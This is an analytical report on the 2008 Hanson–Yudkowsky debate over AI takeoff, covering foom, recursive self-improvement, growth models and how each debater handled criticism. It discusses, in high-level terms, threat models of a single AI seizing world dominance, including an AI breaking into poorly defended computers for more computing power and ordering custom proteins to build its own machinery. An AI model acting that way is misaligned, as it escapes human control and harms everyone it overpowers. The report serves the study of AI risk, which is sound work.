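# The 2008 Hanson–Yudkowsky debate on AI takeoff: did each side answer its critic, and who had the better case?

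## What was debated, by whom and in what form

The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate was an exchange of blog posts, most of them from November and December 2008, between the economist Robin Hanson and the artificial-intelligence theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Both men expected machines to match human intelligence eventually and the world to change very fast once they did, but they disagreed about how concentrated that change would be. Yudkowsky thought a single AI, built by one team, could improve itself until it outclassed everything else on Earth. Hanson thought this very unlikely and expected the growth to spread across many firms and countries, as it had with farming and industry. The usual record of the exchange is Hanson and Yudkowsky's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), a free book of more than 700 pages.

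### The two men in 2008

Hanson worked in AI before he became an economist. The author biography in Google Play's *Robin Hanson* lists master's degrees in physics and philosophy from the University of Chicago, nine years of AI research at Lockheed and NASA, and a doctorate in social science from the California Institute of Technology. Reason's *Robin Hanson* dates the AI work to 1984–1993, so he had been out of the field for fifteen years when the debate took place. He won tenure at George Mason University in 2005, according to an autobiographical note on the prediction-market blog Midas Oracle, and about a year later became a research associate at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In the debate he told readers that he relied mostly on the work of people who study economic growth, and much less on his own experience with computers.

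Yudkowsky worked at the Singularity Institute, a small non-profit later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). His subject was "Friendly AI", the problem of building a very powerful AI whose goals are good for people. He had no doctorate, as he mentioned during the debate in *Is That Your True Rejection?*, a post about the reasons people give for dismissing an idea. The front matter of the 2013 book describes him as the foremost researcher on Friendly AI and recursive self-improvement. Outsiders can learn little from this description, because MIRI published the book and employed him, and very few other people worked on those subjects.

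Neither man was a leading AI researcher, so a reader cannot settle the dispute by deferring to the one with better credentials. Hanson took at face value the view of most older AI researchers that success was many decades away. Yudkowsky relied on a theory he had largely worked out himself, although he objected when Hanson seemed to credit him with the central idea. He said that the notion of an "intelligence explosion", in which a smart mind makes itself smarter and so gets better at improving itself, came from the mathematician I. J. Good, and that numerous AI researchers believed something like it.

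### The exchange and the book

Hanson and Yudkowsky shared a blog, Overcoming Bias, which began in November 2006 as a group project on how to correct for one's own biases. It had a few dozen authors, but according to its *About* page, the two of them wrote most of the posts. Early in 2009 Yudkowsky moved to a sister site, Less Wrong.

The first round took place in June 2008. Hanson had been arguing that history contains a handful of sudden jumps in the rate of growth and that another might be due. Yudkowsky replied on 23 June that Hanson was drawing the wrong graph, and Hanson answered in a post the same day. Later that year they discussed the matter at a conference in Oxford. The main exchange opened on 12 November with Hanson's "Fund UberTool?", about an imaginary company that improves its own tools in private until it can take over most industries. On 18 November each man set out his general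 approach, Yudkowsky in "The Weak Inside View" and Hanson in "Setting the Stage". On 11 December Yudkowsky published a list of his positions, deferring the reasons, and his "Not Taking Over the World" of 15 December closed the sequence. Hanson counts the June posts as part of the debate, which he dates "from June to December 2008" in the post that opens *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011* (2011).

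Carl Shulman, who became a co-blogger on Overcoming Bias in 2012, wrote two guest posts, and the economist James Miller wrote one. All three dealt with computer copies of human brains, which was Hanson's own subject. Shulman argued that the first project with cheap copies could use them as researchers and get far ahead of its rivals, and Miller argued that governments would race each other to develop them. Miller did not always side with Shulman, and pointed out in a comment that a lagging firm with good prospects could raise the money to catch up. Still, Hanson spent part of November answering two additional opponents, and nobody wrote a guest post against Yudkowsky.

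The debate was untidy, with no moderator, agreed motion or fixed turns. Hanson and Yudkowsky often posted on the same day, and several threads ran at once. Yudkowsky ended his June post by saying he had a plane to catch, and in one of his most important November comments he warned that he was rushed and might not be making sense. A gap in the argument may therefore mean that the writer had no answer or only that he had no time that day.

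The first 55 chapters of MIRI's book cover the 2008 debate: 27 posts by Hanson, 25 by Yudkowsky and three by guests. A long postscript adds later material, including a transcript of a live debate in 2011, a summary by the writer Kaj Sotala and a 2013 technical report by Yudkowsky. That report runs to about 150 pages, whereas Hanson's two later posts on the debate fill about a dozen. Readers of the whole book therefore see far more of Yudkowsky's mature case than of Hanson's, and what either man wrote in 2013 shouldn't count towards his case in 2008.

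Under each post in the book, MIRI kept only the four authors' comments and linked to the original page for everyone else's. This matters because the authors were sometimes answering people whose comments the book omits. Hanson added a passage about slavery to his post "Emulations Go Foom" because the comments had concentrated on it, but most of those comments are missing. After his first post, he thanked readers for "lots of thoughtful answers", but the book includes only Yudkowsky's.

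The book's editors made minor updates and corrections, and at least one title changed. Yudkowsky's June essay is "Optimization and the Singularity" in the LessWrong Wiki's index of the posts, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, but "Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion" in the book. Hanson's "AI Go Foom" is dated 10 November but quotes a post of 18 November, so the date must be a misprint.

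### The vocabulary

Takeoff is the period in which machine intelligence goes from a minor force in the world to the dominant one. A "hard" takeoff is very fast, and a "soft" one is gradual.

Foom is a narrower idea, in which one AI goes from unimportant to far beyond everything around it in somewhere between a few weeks and about two years. The two men did not always have the same timescale in mind. When Hanson restated Yudkowsky's argument, he had a computer going from below human intelligence to conquering the world in a few days. In his list of positions in the 2013 book, Yudkowsky said that he thought a foom would look fast to a human, but that his argument did not need it to take a week and would still hold if it took two years. He reasoned that weeks and years are human units. A processor running at two billion cycles a second performs roughly 10^15 sequential operations in a week,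 about 10^17 in two years and about 10^19 in a century, and he thought that this whole range was narrow from the machine's side. Showing only that a takeover in days is absurd therefore does not refute him.

Hanson sometimes used "foom" more loosely. His "Emulations Go Foom" is about an entire economy changing, with no single machine in charge. Yudkowsky replied to this kind of usage with a joke, "Any sufficiently slow FOOM is indistinguishable from an investment opportunity."

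A takeoff is local if it happens inside one project or one machine, rather than across many firms and countries that trade with each other and pick up each other's ideas. A fast takeoff need not be local, and much of the debate makes no sense if the two are confused. Hanson expected fast change but did not expect one team to own the result. He thought the next great transition would take a few years at most, and that the world economy would come out of it doubling every week to month, where it now takes many years.

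Recursive self-improvement means that an AI uses its abilities to improve the processes that produce those abilities. Yudkowsky contrasted this with science. Scientists build on earlier discoveries and so discover more, but with much the same brain as the first farmers had. An AI that understood and could rewrite its own code would have no such fixed part. Hanson used his UberTool company to challenge this contrast, since people have long used tools to make better tools without any one workshop taking over the world.

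An emulation is a working computer copy of a scanned human brain. Hanson first called these copies "bots" and then suggested "ems", which Yudkowsky accepted. Emulation is attractive as a route to machine intelligence because the makers do not have to understand how thinking works, only copy the brain accurately enough that the copy behaves like the original. The alternative in 2008 was "hand-coded" AI, software that people design from their own understanding of intelligence.

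### What they agreed on, and the gap that was left

In "Setting the Stage" Hanson listed seven points on which he and Yudkowsky seemed to agree:

1. Machine intelligence would have an impact, and carry a risk, with almost no precedent, and it deserves thought now.
2. Both hand-coding and brain emulation could work. Hand-coding would take a few big insights and a great many small ones.
3. Machine intelligence will probably arrive within a century, though progress so far does not point strongly to the next few decades.
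4. Many people say silly things on the subject, and the right response is to ignore them. Believing the reverse of what they say is no better.
5. Mathematics and deep insights, probability theory above all, can be powerful compared with trend fitting and crude analogies.
6. Long-run trends in history suggest something about the future, but only weakly.
7. Some people should be working on how to make machine intelligence "friendly".

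This list is Hanson's, and he hedged it with "seem". Yudkowsky's only comment under the post, at least in the 2013 book, is about who invented the intelligence explosion and doesn't address the seven points. His silence on them is weak evidence that he agreed, but nothing in the list conflicts with what he wrote elsewhere.

The fifth and sixth points are real concessions from Hanson. He drew much of his case from long-run growth trends, but he grants that such trends are only suggestive and that deep theory can beat them. He doubted that Yudkowsky's particular theory deserved that kind of trust. The seventh point also narrows their practical disagreement, because Hanson wanted somebody to prepare for machines with bad goals even though he thought Yudkowsky's scenario very improbable.

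Hanson then turned to their differences. A modest one was over whether emulation or hand-coded AI would come first. Hanson guessed emulation, which he wrote was two to six decades away on reasonable projections, while Yudkowsky favoured hand-coded AI. The largest was over the chance that a single hand-coded AI would "suddenly and without warning change from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful". Hanson put this chance at less than 1% and wrote that Yudkowsky seemed to put it at over 10%.

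Those two figures are the closest thing the debate has to a motion. Both come from Hanson, and the second is his impression of Yudkowsky's opinion. It is also only a lower bound, since someone who thinks the event 90% likely also puts it at over 10%. The event requires a single, hand-coded AI that starts out almost powerless and suddenly, without warning to anyone, becomes overwhelmingly strong. If any one of these conditions fails, the outcome counts in Hanson's favor, even if the resulting world is alarming and otherwise much like the one Yudkowsky feared.

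The gap is also smaller than the tone of the posts suggests. Hanson's upper bound of 1% is odds of 1 to 99, and Yudkowsky's lower bound of 10% is odds of 1 to 9, which is eleven times higher. Moving a reader from the first to the second would take evidence that is eleven times more likely to appear if Yudkowsky was right than if he was wrong. That is a lot of evidence, but one strong argument or experiment could provide it. And if the event might end humanity, even Hanson's figure is high enough to justify thinking about it further.

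### Two verdicts

People who ask who won the debate tend to confuse how well each man dealt with criticism with how well he supported his conclusion. The first depends on whether he took on the other's actual argument in its strongest form, and whether the exchange had any effect on his own beliefs. A debater who restates his opponent fairly and replies point by point can still be wrong because his starting assumptions were bad, and one who talks past every objection can turn out to be right. Patience with critics is some evidence of good judgement, but it is little evidence on the disputed questions, such as whether AI teams will keep their secrets.

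This report begins with the argument about speed, since the case for one project outrunning the rest of the world depends partly on how fast the leader can grow. It then examines how Hanson and Yudkowsky handled each other's objections in 2008, and whether their failure to agree, then and again on stage in 2011, means that they were not listening. The next part covers what an informed observer should have believed in December 2008, given the evidence available then. The record since then comes last, because anyone who starts from today's AI systems will find it hard not to read them into posts written before such systems existed.

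## How fast machine intelligence would grow

Hanson and Yudkowsky both expected a fast transition. At the slow end of Hanson's forecast, the economy would double every month, growing about four-thousandfold in a year. Yudkowsky expected an even faster and much less regular transition. Hanson started from the long record of growth on Earth, while Yudkowsky asked what happens when a mind can rewrite itself.

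### Optimization as search

Yudkowsky's basic concept was the optimization process, meaning anything that hits small targets in a very large space of possibilities. His example was a car. Randomly rearranging its atoms would almost never produce a vehicle, let alone a good one. A car exists only because something searched for it, and the less likely an object is to arise by chance, the more powerful the search must have been. Finding the best item among a trillion takes about forty bits of optimization, because halving a trillion candidates forty times leaves roughly one.

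In Yudkowsky's account, the Earth has had two important optimizers, natural selection and the human mind. Selection needs millions of years to produce a complex new design, while a programmer can design a machine with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon. But he thought that what each optimizer produced did little to improve the optimizer itself. Selection makes better cats, but the cats do almost nothing to improve selection, and scientists accumulate discoveries while their brains stay the same. He called the part that does the searching, which seldom changes, the "protected" level. Sex did change it, by letting selection recombine genes from two parents, and he thought that evolution moved faster afterwards.

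An AI that understood its own code could change any part of how it thinks. If a programmer asks an advanced AI to write a chess program, the AI is no smarter once it has finished. But if the programmer asks for a better method of storing and retrieving memories, and the AI's own memory uses the old method, it can install the new one in itself and approach its next task with a better mind. Yudkowsky reserved the word "recursion" for this second case. He thought people underrated it because they can't observe how their own brains work, and so they credit their achievements to visible things such as books and the scientific method.

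He divided the speed of any search into three factors: how good and how plentiful the nearby improvements are, how much computing power or other resource the searcher has, and how efficiently it uses that resource. He then listed reasons why the speed might jump:

- In a cascade, one development opens the way to the next. Farming led to trade, trade to records of debt, and records of debt to writing.
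- In a cycle, the output of a process becomes its input, as when an investor reinvests interest.
- An insight is a piece of knowledge that makes a whole class of problems cheap to solve, as calculus did for physics.
- Recursion applies all of this to the mind that is doing the searching.

Yudkowsky added "magic", meaning that a smarter mind would find methods nobody had foreseen, just as the Victorians did not foresee nanotechnology. Nobody can estimate how large such surprises would be, so this item adds little to the argument beyond a warning not to treat one's own imagination as a limit.

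### From chain reactions to equations

Yudkowsky's model for a cycle was the first nuclear reactor, a pile of graphite and uranium that Enrico Fermi's team built in a squash court at the University of Chicago. A uranium atom that splits releases neutrons, and some of these split other atoms. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of further splittings that each splitting causes. The reaction grows if k is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. Fermi calculated that k would pass 1 between the pile's fifty-sixth and fifty-seventh layers, though the last layer was much like the others. On 2 December 1942 k reached 1.0006, and the neutron intensity doubled every two minutes. At a k of 0.9994, the intensity would have levelled off.

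For a self-improving program, k is the amount of further improvement each improvement produces. Yudkowsky applied it to an optimizing compiler, a program that translates other programs into machine code and makes them run faster. Suppose the compiler optimizes its own code, becomes 20% faster, and uses the time saved to look for more speedups. If the gains scale linearly, a second pass brings the total gain to 24% and a third to 24.8%, and the total never exceeds 25%. Each gain is a fifth of the one before, so k is 0.2.

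At the k of 1.0006 in Fermi's reactor, output doubles in about 1,155 generations of neutrons. This took two minutes because some neutrons emerge only after a delay. Yudkowsky pointed out that a mass of plutonium that did not need the delayed neutrons could double its output in a tenth of a second with the same k. He meant this as a warning that people might have no time to react. But it also shows that a k above 1 means only that growth continues, and that the pace depends on how long each round takes. A round of self-improvement might take seconds if it consists of editing code, and months if it requires a new kind of chip.

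Yudkowsky's post "Recursive Self-Improvement" of 1 December (reprinted in Hanson and Yudkowsky) expressed recursion mathematically. Suppose a bond pays ten dollars a year and its owner spends the money. Total receipts after t years are y = m·t, with m equal to ten, which is a straight line. If the owner instead buys more bonds with every payment, the rate of earning depends on the amount already built up. The equation becomes dy/dt = m·y, where m is now the interest rate, and its solution is the exponential curve y = e^(mt), leaving aside the starting sum. More generally, Yudkowsky replaced y = f(t), in which something outside the system drives it at a pace fixed by time, with dy/dt = f(y), in which the system's current level determines how fast it rises.

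The change is more drastic when f is already exponential. Yudkowsky imagined chip engineers who were software running on the chips they designed. If chips double in speed after every eighteen months of the engineers' work, the first doubling takes eighteen months. The next takes nine, because the engineers now think twice as fast, and the one after that takes four and a half. Infinitely many doublings fit into three years, so the equation gives infinite speed at the end of that time. Physics rules that out, and Yudkowsky said the scenario was not remotely realistic. He used it to distinguish engineers who run on computers from engineers who merely use them.

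Yudkowsky also proposed testing for a strong feedback loop by giving the system a windfall and seeing whether its progress speeds up. If Intel's engineers had received sealed computers from 2018, he guessed, chips would have kept doubling about every seventeen months instead of eighteen. Engineers who themselves ran on chips six doublings ahead would work sixty-four times as fast. Tim Tyler, a commenter whom Yudkowsky had cast as his opponent, replied in a comment on *Sustained Strong Recursion* that he had not said what Yudkowsky attributed to him. He was still happy to argue that each generation of chips speeds up the next, and he called the engineers' computer speed "the wrong sum". His reply exposes a weakness in the test. If the loop runs through accumulated designs and know-how, the test will miss most of it, because the sealed computers contain none of that knowledge.

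A simple model, which is neither Hanson's nor Yudkowsky's, shows how much growth depends on the returns to being more capable. In it, capability y starts at 1 and grows according to dy/dt = y^p, where p is the strength of those returns. The solution is y = e^t if p = 1, and y = [1 + (1 − p)t]^(1/(1 − p)) otherwise.

| p | y at t = 5 | y at t = 9 | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 | 30 | each doubling takes longer than the last |
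| 0.9 | 58 | 613 | each doubling takes longer than the last |
| 1 | 148 | 8,103 | all doublings take the same time |
| 1.1 | 1,024 | 10 billion | doublings get shorter, and y becomes infinite at t = 10 |
| 2 | already infinite | already infinite | y becomes infinite at t = 1 |

Raising p from 0.9 to 1.1 multiplies the result at t = 9 by about sixteen million. Nobody in 2008 could have measured the returns to machine intelligence at all, let alone that precisely, because no machine of the right kind existed. Yudkowsky would have agreed that the equation was too crude for forecasting. He wrote that he did not think such equations could really describe a self-improving AI, and he used them to explain why the future need not continue the past.

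### "Flatline or blow up"

Yudkowsky did draw one firm conclusion from the structure of his argument, which was that a mind that uses its improvements to improve itself further should either "flatline or blow up". Under constant selection pressure, he argued, brains had improved at a steady or slightly accelerating rate. Brains had then stayed constant while knowledge grew exponentially or faster. If that knowledge is now used to improve the mind that produces it, slightly high returns compound into an explosion, and slightly low returns make the process peter out. A gradual takeoff would need returns that diminish at exactly the right rate, which he called a narrow "keyhole".

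The table supports Yudkowsky on how sensitive the outcome is, but not on his claim that there are only two outcomes. At any p between 0 and 1, which covers a wide range of possible returns, capability keeps rising without limit, although each doubling takes longer than the last. A flatline requires something more, such as a hard ceiling or a k below 1. The keyhole is narrow only if growth must be steadily exponential or keep to a pace that people would find comfortable.

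Yudkowsky's remark about processor steps bears on that last possibility. On his scale, a week is about 10^15 steps and a century about 10^19, a difference of only four powers of ten. Suppose, for illustration, that someone has no idea whether an AI needs 10^10 steps or 10^25 to get from mediocre to overwhelming. It would be something of a coincidence if the answer fell in the part of that range that feels gradual to people. This is a good reply to anyone who expects the change to take decades simply because large changes usually do.

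But the same reasoning also weakens his own forecast. A week and two years differ only by a factor of about 100, and that range is no easier to hit by luck than the range from two years to a century. On 1 December he had defined "fast" as weeks or hours rather than years or decades, but ten days later he accepted two years. The argument also assumes that processor steps are what limits progress. Experiments, chip factories and human programmers do not speed up with the AI's processors, so an AI that has to wait for them can improve only at something like a human pace. Yudkowsky expected a clever enough AI to find ways around the waiting. He suggested that it might order custom proteins over the Internet, with a turnaround of seventy-two hours, and use them to build its own molecular machinery. Hanson replied that this assumed extreme intelligence in a week-old machine.

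J. S. Hall pointed out a gap earlier in the argument. People might eventually be able to build a mind equal to their own, which could then build another at the same level, without either mind being clever enough to keep improving itself without limit. Yudkowsky placed the decisive threshold at the point where an AI could do AI theory as human researchers do, well enough to rewrite the field's standard textbook. He called this an untrustworthy guess, but said he did not know what else to rely on.

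Recursion was Yudkowsky's largest reason for expecting fast growth, but he had others. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while the processors of 2008 ran at about two billion cycles a second. He concluded that hardware was already far ahead of theory, so getting the theory right could release a great deal of speed at once. He also described an AI improving itself so slowly that its planned changes would take fifty years. It might break into badly defended computers or rent more machines, and end up with ten thousand times the computing power. Even if this made it only ten times as fast, the fifty years would shrink to five, and every later improvement would apply to all of the new hardware. This scenario doesn't require p to be above 1, but it does require an AI that can make good use of more hardware, which Yudkowsky said a merely stupid program could not do.

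### Hanson's forecast from past growth

Hanson's forecast needed no theory of minds. In his reading, history consists of long periods of steady growth, broken by rare and sudden shifts to a faster mode. He knew of perhaps four such shifts:

- animal brains, about 600 million years ago
- humans, about 2 million years ago
- farming, about 10,000 years ago
- industry, about 200 years ago

Each date is between fifty and three hundred times more recent than the one before. The statistics suggested to Hanson that another shift was perhaps already due, and that it would be well overdue in a century. He used the same statistics to forecast a transition lasting a few years at most, followed by a doubling every week to month. He estimated that farming had raised the growth rate about a hundredfold, and thought that the last three shifts were of similar size. An economy that doubled every eight years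 would double about once a month if it sped up a hundredfold, so his forecast roughly follows from assuming that the next shift will resemble the earlier ones.

Yudkowsky objected that Hanson's forecast was the same whatever the next innovation turned out to be. He could believe that a series of drugs, each adding five IQ points, would cut the economy's doubling time to about seven years, but not that an AI thinking millions of times faster than people would be limited to a doubling time of one month. Hanson answered that his estimate was unconditional, an average over the possible innovations, and that different innovations could well bring different growth rates. This is a sound defence, but the average is of little use to someone who wants to know what a self-improving AI would do, because they have already specified the innovation.

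Yudkowsky then asked how surprised Hanson would be if the series stopped. Hanson put the chance that it would not continue roughly as before at between 1/4 and 1/2, which he described as "only one or two bits of surprise". An event with a probability of 1/2 has one bit of surprise, and an event with a probability of 1/4 has two.

Four data points could hardly justify more confidence than that. The series also contributes little to Hanson's main conclusion. He put the chance of a single AI suddenly rising to overwhelming power at less than 1%. If the series has at least a 25% chance of failing, such an event can account for at most one in twenty-five of the failures. The dates of farming and industry give no basis for dividing up those failures. The low figure must come from his other argument, that useful knowledge leaks between competitors and keeps any leader from getting far ahead.

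Hanson also tested Yudkowsky's theory against history. If changes to the protected level matter most, the biggest increases in growth should coincide with the start of natural selection and of human culture, and the next biggest with cells, sex, writing and science. Hanson went through five landmarks in the fossil record, from the first cells 3.8 billion years ago to the first animals with many cells 0.6 billion years ago. Perhaps two of them matched the second group of changes, and none matched the first. He argued that the theory fitted later history no better, since few early farmers could write and writing did little for their crops. Scientific thinking had also appeared in many times and places without starting an industrial revolution, and Hanson attributed the one that did happen to networks of specialists.

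Yudkowsky replied that Hanson had read too much into his remarks, and that growth in numbers is a poor measure of progress in design. For example, a new kind of wolf that burns 10% more energy and hunts 20% better may replace the old kind and leave fewer wolves alive, because prey is limited. He added that changes to the protected level are so rare that ordinary discoveries, each making others possible, account for most of the record.

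Both points are reasonable, but if growth figures can't be evidence against the theory, they can't be evidence for it either. Hanson asked why anyone should expect a future change at this level to bring a speed-up if past ones had not. Yudkowsky answered that he needed history only for easy questions, such as whether rabbits lived before the Cambrian period. He also counted as easy the question of whether the curves fall in the narrow range that permits a gradual takeoff. That question does not look easy, since in the illustration above, moving from 0.9 to 1.1 turns slow growth into an explosion.

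### Do returns diminish?

Yudkowsky's main evidence on returns was the comparison between chimpanzees and humans. The two lineages split a few million years ago and, by his figure, share 95% of their genetic material. The human brain is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, and our prefrontal cortex is six times as large as one would expect in a primate of our build. Yet only humans can build reactors. He saw no sign that the later steps had been harder than the earlier ones, since the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Homo habilis* to *Homo erectus*. He concluded that natural selection, a blind search under constant pressure, had not met diminishing returns, at least up to the human level. He thought it odd to suppose that intelligent designers would do worse.

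Hanson thought a factor of four was far from enough to show this. He wrote that the result deserved publication if it was new, though journals would want more analysis than Yudkowsky had given. Yudkowsky admitted that he did not know whether anyone had studied the question, but said the comparison was good enough for his purpose.

The comparison between chimpanzees and humans is good enough to show that there is no barrier just below human intelligence, but not how much ability each extra unit of brain adds. Yudkowsky raised the possibility that humans have little more mental power than chimpanzees and waste less of it because of a few changes in how the brain is organized. In that case, another sixfold increase in processing power would not take an AI from human to superhuman. He claimed only that the comparison "lightly suggests" a threshold, which is about as strong a conclusion as one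 lineage can support.

Both men gave plausible accounts of what would happen beyond the human level, but neither had data. Hanson expected the usual pattern in engineering, where people find the easy gains first and the remaining ones are hard. He thought the makers of brain emulations would quickly cut costs by several orders of magnitude and then struggle to cut them further. Yudkowsky asked why the easy gains should run out at or before the level of human brains, and why they should do so in just the way a smooth takeoff requires. That is a fair challenge to anyone who confidently predicts a smooth takeoff, but it doesn't show that gains would stay easy beyond the human level.

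The only actual experiment the debate had to discuss was EURISKO, a program that Douglas Lenat wrote around the start of the 1980s. It used heuristics, or rules of thumb, such as "investigate extreme cases". Some of these proposed new heuristics and could also modify themselves. Lenat spent most of his conceptual effort on finding a notation in which the rules could change one another without breaking. EURISKO designed circuits, as well as fleets for the war game Traveller, in which it became champion without ever having played a human before. Its progress then stalled, even though Lenat helped it weed out bad rules.

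Yudkowsky thought EURISKO was in one sense more recursive than either humans or natural selection. He attributed its failure to a lack of insight, which meant that each improvement led to too few others and k stayed below 1. Hanson pointed out that Lenat had his own explanation, which had led him to Cyc, a project to give a computer a huge stock of everyday knowledge. Hanson found Lenat's view plausible. It fitted his own belief that minds depend more on content, the many small pieces of knowledge and skill they accumulate, than on architecture, the few most basic features of their design.

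The stall does not favour either man much, because Yudkowsky expected weak self-improvers to stall and Hanson expected self-improvers in general to do so. But it refutes the naive idea that a program takes off as soon as it can edit its own rules. It also shows why Yudkowsky's theory was hard to test on weak programs, since he could always say that a program that failed had not reached the threshold. To his credit, he named outcomes above the threshold that would count against him. One was a self-modifying AI that climbs from stupidity to the level of a very smart human and then stops. Another was an AI that its programmers push smoothly up to the human level and well past it, without the AI ever gaining insight into its own workings and rapidly improving itself.

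Hanson also objected more generally to the emphasis on recursion, because the world is already full of feedback loops. He had made this point with his UberTool example, and he repeated it in a comment on Yudkowsky's post about recursion. Many innovations, he wrote, widen the range of things that people can deliberately change, and each addition helps everything else grow, yet the overall growth rate has very rarely changed. He asked why Yudkowsky reserved the word "recursive" for changes to a mind's architecture.

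Simple algebra supports this argument. If several loops each add to growth in proportion to what already exists, then dy/dt = a·y + b·y + c·y = (a + b + c)·y, which is still a plain exponential. Adding more loops of this kind raises the growth rate, but the new rate is still constant. Yudkowsky's best reply was that all the loops so far have run through human brains, which have stayed the same. If the brains improve too, a, b and c may rise with y. If their sum rises even as slowly as y^0.1, the equation becomes dy/dt = y^1.1, and y reaches infinity in finite time. If harder problems offset the gains from better minds, this does not happen. A loop that improves the mind itself could therefore affect growth in a way that earlier loops did not, but this again depends on returns.

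Later writers have used "recursive self-improvement" more broadly than Yudkowsky did. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* applies the term to a range of AI development, from humans doing almost all the work to AI doing most of it. Under this broader usage, Hanson's cycles of tools and Yudkowsky's self-rewriting mind differ only in degree.

Yudkowsky also saw room for large gains because he thought evolution had designed the brain badly. He noted that neurons are slow, and he compared people writing computer code to someone without a visual cortex painting a picture one dot at a time. He suspected that a desktop computer from 2008, perhaps even one from 1996, could run a mind roughly as formidable as a human one, but said he had no real numbers behind the estimate. Hanson objected that seeing a flaw is a long way from being able to fix it. In June he had written that an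 AI with full power to change itself might not have nearly enough wisdom to do so usefully.

Hanson developed the idea in a satire about a "super-city theory", whose discoverers design a perfect city and take over the world. The book prints it among the posts of 2008, but its web address dates it to February 2010. Cities have many visible faults, but their parts depend on one another in ways no planner fully understands. Hanson thought minds were similar, and that "you just never know enough to manage a vast redesign". Yudkowsky could answer that an AI would have its own source code and could test changes on copies. This would make gradual improvement faster, but it doesn't show how much improvement is possible.

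### Which abstractions to trust

The two men could not settle the matter by calculation because they disagreed about which concepts to use. Yudkowsky thought the right method depends on the problem. Engineers can plot a moon rocket's path before anyone has flown one because they understand each part precisely. For an ordinary building project, it is safer to take the "outside view" and ask how long similar projects took, because planners are reliably too optimistic. Neither method suits events with new causes. For these he proposed the "weak inside view", which means modeling the causes but drawing only loose, qualitative conclusions, and only when one conclusion has much stronger support than the alternatives. He was sure, for example, that technology would advance faster if engineers thought a million times faster, but he would not say by how much.

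Hanson rejected the contrast between deep causes and surface analogies. He argued that every description leaves something out and should be judged by whether it suits its purpose. Someone packing a hammer needs to know its volume and mass, while someone hanging it on a wall as decoration needs to know its texture and colour. He wanted to analyse a system that grows by adding to its own knowledge with concepts from the economics of growth, because thousands of researchers had spent decades testing them on other such systems. Since new concepts are easy to invent, his rule was to test them on familiar cases before applying them to distant ones.

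Yudkowsky's strongest reply was that all this testing had left out the variable that mattered, the speed of thought. His example was Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. The record fits equally well whether chips improve with the passing years or with the amount of thinking that engineers put in. No one can separate these two explanations while engineers think at a constant speed, but they lead to very different forecasts for a world in which engineers think faster. Growth economics has the same limitation, since every economy economists have studied ran on ordinary human brains.

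Yudkowsky at first supposed that economists did not study where discoveries come from, but he withdrew this when Hanson and another commenter pointed him to relevant papers. After reading some, he objected to a model in which people produce new ideas by combining old ones. A hundred ideas taken three at a time give 161,700 combinations, far more than anyone can explore. The model's results therefore depend only on there being more possible ideas than people to explore them, he argued, so a good fit to the data confirms only that fact, not the model's account of how ideas arise.

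Hanson did not claim that the model was realistic. He asked what followed from its faults, and whether Yudkowsky's concepts were any better. He wrote that there was "no free lunch in vetting", and that the remoteness of a topic is no reason to trust an untested idea about it. In a comment on the post that set out Hanson's rule, Yudkowsky had already asked how anyone could have foreseen the rise of humans using only concepts tested before humans existed. Hanson had allowed that observers in that position might well have lacked the evidence to do a decent job. His rule is limited in that it may leave a forecaster with nothing useful to say when something truly new is coming, but this doesn't make an untested theory true.

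Hanson and Yudkowsky each correctly identified a weakness in the other's method. Economists had never tested their models on workers whose minds improve, so Hanson could not simply assume the models would be reliable for self-improving AI. By Yudkowsky's own description, his method supports only loose conclusions, and only when the evidence strongly favors them. The claim that progress would speed up meets that standard, and Hanson accepted something close to it. The method does not support Yudkowsky's claim that progress would "flatline or blow up", because that depends on how strong the returns are, and he had no estimate of them.

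At the start of the debate, in "Setting the Stage", Hanson complained that earlier accounts of a hard takeoff were "pretty hand-wavy" compared with the literature on economic growth, and he asked for the best available analysis so that he could criticize it. Yudkowsky's fullest answer came in 2013 with "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics", the long technical report at the end of his book with Hanson. Its central quantity is "returns on cognitive reinvestment", the extent to which more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms produce mental work that in turn yields bigger, faster or better-designed minds. Yudkowsky also goes through the evidence that people on various sides had cited, including human evolution, Moore's law and the progress of chess programs, and discusses how to interpret it.

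This states the problem much better than anything Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 and puts the disagreement where the equations suggest it belongs, but it still doesn't supply the missing number. He proposed as a next step that each side write down its curves for return on investment and say which curves it thinks history has ruled out. He left that work as a set of open questions, so even in 2013 he had no measured curve to show that returns would be strong enough for an intelligence explosion.

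## How well each answered the other in 2008

Hanson and Yudkowsky asked each other many direct questions in November and December 2008, and some of the answers were late, partial or about something else. Since anyone who likes one of them can find a post in which their favorite is patient and the other is not, it is fairer to decide what counts as a good answer before checking the dated exchanges.

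### Five tests

The philosopher Daniel Dennett popularized four rules for criticizing people fairly, which he credited to the game theorist Anatol Rapoport. The Marginalian (2014) quotes him recommending them as an antidote to caricaturing one's opponents. Steele lists them in *Use Rapoport's Rules for Better Conversations and Disagreements*. The critic first restates the other person's position so well that they wish they had put it that way themselves. He then lists the points on which they agree, mentions anything he has learned from them, and may criticize only after that. Dennett worded the rules himself, from his memory of letters that were lost. In a note in RationalWiki's *Rapoport's Rules*, he traces the ideas to Rapoport's work of 1960 and 1961, which credited the rule about restating to Carl Rogers.

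The economist Bryan Caplan turned the same idea into a contest, the "ideological Turing test", after Paul Krugman claimed that liberals can simulate conservatives but not vice versa. Caplan, a libertarian, proposed to join five liberal social scientists in a chat room, where liberal readers would question all six for an hour and then vote on who was the impostor. Krugman would do the same among libertarians. In his original Econlib post (2011), Caplan offered to bet that he would fool more voters than Krugman. Noahpinion's *Against Ideological Turing Test* (2014) reprints the design.

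Neither method checks whether a critic ever answers an objection. A debater could restate his opponent beautifully, thank him for the insight, and then change the subject. Some ordinary standards of argument fill the gap, which gives five tests:

1. Does he restate the other's view in a form that the other accepts?
2. Does he answer the strongest objection to his own view?
3. Does he concede specific points?
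4. Does he correct an error when someone shows it to him?
5. Does he say what the dispute turns on?

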